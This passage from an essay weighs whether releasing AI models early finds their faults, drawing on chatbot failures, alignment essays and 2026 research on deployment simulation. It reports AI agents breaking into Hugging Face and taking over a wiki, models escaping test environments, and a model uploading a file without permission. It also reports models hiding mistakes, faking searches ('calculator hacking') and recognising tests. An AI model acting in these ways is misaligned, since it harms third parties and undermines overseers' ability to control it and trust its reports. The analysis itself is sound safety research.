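Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought the statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A fault that nobody has noticed produces no such evidence, so that standard would favour release when developers know least about a model's faults. GPT-2 is also an awkward example of the old approach, since OpenAI released it in progressively larger versions during 2019, which looks a lot like iterative deployment.

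In 2026 OpenAI began using the term "iterative deployment" more narrowly, for monitored use inside the company. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. While a limited group used it internally, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the public played no part in finding the faults.

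In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally was becoming riskier too. The company had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, so a fault can do harm at two stages before release.

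### What has to be true for early release to work

Early release finds faults cheaply only if four conditions hold:

- the faults show themselves in use
- someone who sees a fault reports it
- the company can reverse the fault and is willing to
- little harm happens in the meantime.

Anyone could see the faults in Tay's tweets, the AI Overviews glue recipe and Galactica's account of bears in space, but it took a mathematician to see what was wrong with Galactica's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Researchers had to measure how often AI Overviews were wrong and how poorly their links supported them, because years of mass use had not revealed either.

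People reported faults in all four products, but a report does little good unless someone acts on it. Gizmodo covered the deadly mushroom recipe nine months before Google's US launch, and a user complained about "Sidney" on Microsoft's forum 76 days before the Bing preview. Google may have learned something from its trial, since 9to5Google (2024) wrote five days after the launch that Overviews seemed less common than a year earlier. The launched version still passed on dangerous advice.

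The companies acted once a failure became widely known. Meta knew about Galactica's invented references before launch but withdrew the demo only after two days of criticism. These companies seem to have responded more to embarrassment than to information about the faults. This pattern is reassuring about conspicuous failures, but not about errors like the museum's wrong opening date. The companies also differed in how easily they could reverse a release, since Google and Microsoft ran their products on their own servers, whereas Meta had already published Galactica's weights.

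The known harm was mostly offence, confusion and embarrassment. To see whether it would stay small elsewhere, we can extend the waiting-time formula:

expected harm = h × (1/r + N × p × T)

Here h is the average harm per encounter with the fault, and T is the response time in days. As before, N is the number of uses a day, p is the chance that a use shows the fault, and r is the chance that someone who sees the fault publishes it. The average number of encounters is 1/r up to the first public report and N × p × T during the response.

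In the earlier example, users encountered the fault 100 times before the first report and about 114 times during the 8-day response. If the company instead releases the product to 1% of its users, they encounter the fault about once during the response, but still 100 times before the first report, and the average wait for that report rises from 7 days to 700. The smaller release therefore cuts total encounters by only about half, and a small trial can take years to find a rare fault.

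But if someone checks every reply in the small trial and recognises the fault whenever it appears, r is 1, the average wait falls back to 7 days, and only about two people encounter the fault in total. This is a good reason for OpenAI's move towards limited, monitored use, provided the reviewers know what to look for. OpenAI's tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o did not check for flattery.

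No arrangement of this kind helps if h is enormous, because even one encounter would do too much harm. OpenAI's rules for severe risks reflect this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm as one criterion for preparing against a risk in advance.

Testers could also have found some of these faults without a public release. A few testers paid to make Tay say something vile would probably have found the "repeat after me" command within a day, and a few dozen scientists could have exposed Galactica's errors privately. The glue answer from AI Overviews is better evidence for mass release, because a tester would have been unlikely to try that search. The record therefore supports Reid's point about millions of users more than Lee's point about unpredictable misuse of Tay.

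None of the four cases includes a comparison with a similar product that the company held back and tested for longer. Without one, we can tell that release found faults, but not that it found them with less harm or expense than longer testing would have.

### Problems that trial and error does not reveal

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and revise it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that this generally works well. Wentworth argues that if it also works for advanced AI, humanity will probably survive, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on situations where this method fails.

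The process that corrects visible problems can also hide others. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers learn to stop the program from reporting errors, so fewer appear on the dashboard, but customers have the same trouble as before. He thinks training an AI on human approval works similarly, correcting faults that people notice and favouring those they systematically overlook, even in a model with modest abilities.

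The GPT-4o flattery episode partly fits this description, because the update used users' thumbs-up ratings and the milder flattery remained after the rollback. But it also shows a limit to the argument, because the public noticed the extreme version within a day or two despite the training on approval.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works as promised, and the plans spread before anyone asks whether the design could be turned into a bomb. Testing whether the generator produced power as intended would not have led anyone to ask that.

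His historical example is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but the damage to people's health took decades to become apparent. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large population, which is effectively what happened when companies sold the fuel. The four chatbot failures aren't evidence against this objection, because they all involved replies that were already bad when users read them. If a chatbot slowly made people worse at judging evidence, users couldn't capture that harm in a screenshot.

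In a partial reply, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) imagines an extremely careful team improving an AI that is fairly "corrigible", meaning it accepts correction, until it is fully so. Harms thinks building a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but disputes that anyone can know it would fail.

Harms puts the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about what the developers want. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. Harms offers these figures as thinking out loud, and the calculation assumes the dangers are independent. If a team careful enough to avoid one were also likely to avoid the others, the chance of avoiding all three would be higher.

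In a reply under the essay, Wentworth objects that people who measure something easy instead of what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are related. He adds that market feedback helps some fields avoid this mistake, but only if enough customers can recognise a problem. That condition explains much of the difference between the glue answer and flattery, which is harder for users to recognise as a fault. It also suggests that a company relying on iteration can fix its obvious faults quickly while leaving in place those its customers don't notice.

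### Systems that behave well under observation

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) compares AI with cars. Manufacturers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and if a defect still gets through, the usual result is a few accidents and a recall. This works because a car in a test behaves much as it will in traffic. Karnofsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, gives four reasons why an AI might not:

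| Karnofsky's name for the problem | Why a good test result could mislead |
|---|---|
| Lance Armstrong | Training may have taught the AI to conceal bad behaviour, as the cyclist concealed his doping |
| King Lear | The AI may behave well while people control it and differently once it has power, like Lear's daughters |
| Lab mice | Today's AI may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters |
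| First contact | Future AI may be so far beyond human ability that past experience is no guide |

Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to switch on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by understanding the device responsible. Neither method transfers easily to AI, because nobody can safely test what an AI would do with a real chance to take control, and researchers still can't fully explain how large models work.

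Tay, Galactica, AI Overviews and Copilot provide little evidence about this objection. None of them had any known ability to recognise an observer and hide a fault, so the quick discovery of their faults doesn't show that people would quickly find faults in a system with that ability.

Recent models do recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the tests were easy to recognise because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a particular file. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 also mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of cases, depending on the test, compared with 0.018%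 in real use.

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in it. If it behaves differently, developers have more reason to study real use, so this evidence strengthens one part of the case for deployment. But studying real use doesn't solve the King Lear problem, because ordinary users don't give a chatbot the opportunities that worry Karnofsky.

His lab mice problem has become less severe since 2022, when he thought AI was not yet advanced enough to deceive and manipulate people in the ways researchers wanted to study. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases of models hiding mistakes from users, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, a Reuters report. Developers can now study some of this behaviour directly. Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly credit this to building more capable systems gradually, but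 most of the benefit comes from building and studying the systems, which doesn't require a public launch.

### Do early failures leave companies better prepared?

Supporters can reply to both essays that a company gains more from a failure than a fix for one fault. It may hire safety staff, build monitoring and get used to stopping a launch, all of which will still be in place when a more dangerous problem appears.

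OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this reply some support. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Some of the increase came from new staff and some from researchers who changed projects. When a model reached the internet during training in September, the company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

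The company also became more willing to hold back a product. In late September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. A successor followed nearly two months later, amid heated competition with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google faced similar competitive pressure in 2024 and kept AI Overviews online.

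The older cases are less encouraging. Microsoft could have learned from Tay when it opened the Bing preview seven years later, and from the Sydney episode before Copilot began threatening people a year after that. Meta released Galactica three months after BlenderBot 3 drew complaints about false and offensive output. What both companies learned may have helped them avoid other failures that outsiders would never see, but there is no clear improvement from one episode to the next in the public record.

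OpenAI's changes also followed a break-in at another company, which is far more serious than an embarrassing chatbot reply. If companies invest in safety only after incidents that serious, small early failures are less useful as preparation than the argument assumes. Better preparation may still not be enough. In September OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

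### Do the conditions still hold in 2026?

Most of these conditions have become harder to meet. The newest systems are agents, which run programs and use websites instead of only writing replies, and they can affect people who never chose to use them. The attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta separately reported models escaping from test environments. Delaying the public launch would not have prevented this kind of harm, and discovering it would not have required an early launch.

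Users may also see no sign of an agent's misconduct. In October 2025 OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. When the model couldn't find what it needed, it uploaded a file to a temporary file-hosting service and later tried to cite that file, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The upload succeeded but the citation failed, Hürriyet Daily News reported. OpenAI disclosed the case on 16 September 2026, about eleven months later. Those dates don't show how much of that delay came before OpenAI discovered the upload and how much came after.

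With Tay, the public had the evidence as soon as Microsoft did. With agents, the company often has the only good record of what happened and decides when others learn of a problem. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to CNA. It also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

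The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. When OpenAI disclosed the upload, it also adopted a framework for publishing such cases even when they caused no harm. The framework should shorten the delay, though OpenAI's own staff still decide which cases to investigate and publish.

Fewer people may have access to the strongest models. In June the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By November employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories or stop training more advanced ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem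 lançadas* (2026), which summarises an Axios investigation based on accounts from more than two dozen people, adds that neither company had decided to do so across its next generation of models.

Every response time in the four chatbot cases starts from an outsider's report. If a company uses a model only internally, the model can't embarrass it in public, and there might be no such report. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system internal does not eliminate its risks.

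Outside specialists could replace some of the lost scrutiny. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. These evaluators are much more likely than ordinary users to recognise a subtle fault, which raises r. But four small organisations cannot match the variety of requests that hundreds of millions of people type, so they could easily miss a fault that depends on an unusual request.

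### Forecasting faults before release

A developer can recover some of that variety by reusing old conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe deployment simulation, a method to estimate, before a new model's public release, how often it will misbehave.

The researchers take a random sample of conversations with an existing model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the new replies for known types of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new types. If 20 of 100,000 replies contain harassment, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the model is released, they check real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

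The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Four of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 give an idea of how the forecasts varied:

| Type of misbehaviour | Previous model, per 100,000 replies | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
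| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

For prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of 13 (54%). The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results, so those forecasts were blind but not made entirely in advance.

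The method was less successful at predicting exact rates. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. It would therefore help developers most when a new model behaves very differently from the old one, which is also when they most need a warning.

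The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most errors of this size to differences between the simulation and the real product. With those differences removed, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. They also found that their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release that introduced it, although this is only one fault, and a fairly common one.

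The simulated conversations were much harder for models to recognise as tests than OpenAI's standard ones. On three measures of whether a model could tell or suspected that it was in a test, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. This partly answers Karnofsky's concern about behaviour under observation, at least for ordinary conversations. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. But when the researchers gave a simulator enough information about the original setting, another model could barely distinguish its results from real ones.

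Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method. Forecasts made with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made with OpenAI's recent private data. An independent group that could run the new model could therefore roughly check a company's forecasts without seeing its users' conversations.

Simulations can still miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but a product with 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times on the first day. Reid's remark about millions of users still holds for faults this rare, and the public would be the first to encounter them.

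The simulation also needs someone to specify what counts as a fault. Replaying ordinary ChatGPT conversations in April 2025 would probably have produced many flattering replies, but OpenAI had no test that would have flagged them. Old conversations also can't show how people will treat an unfamiliar product. Microsoft could have replayed millions of affectionate XiaoIce chats through Tay and found no one asking it to repeat a Nazi slogan.
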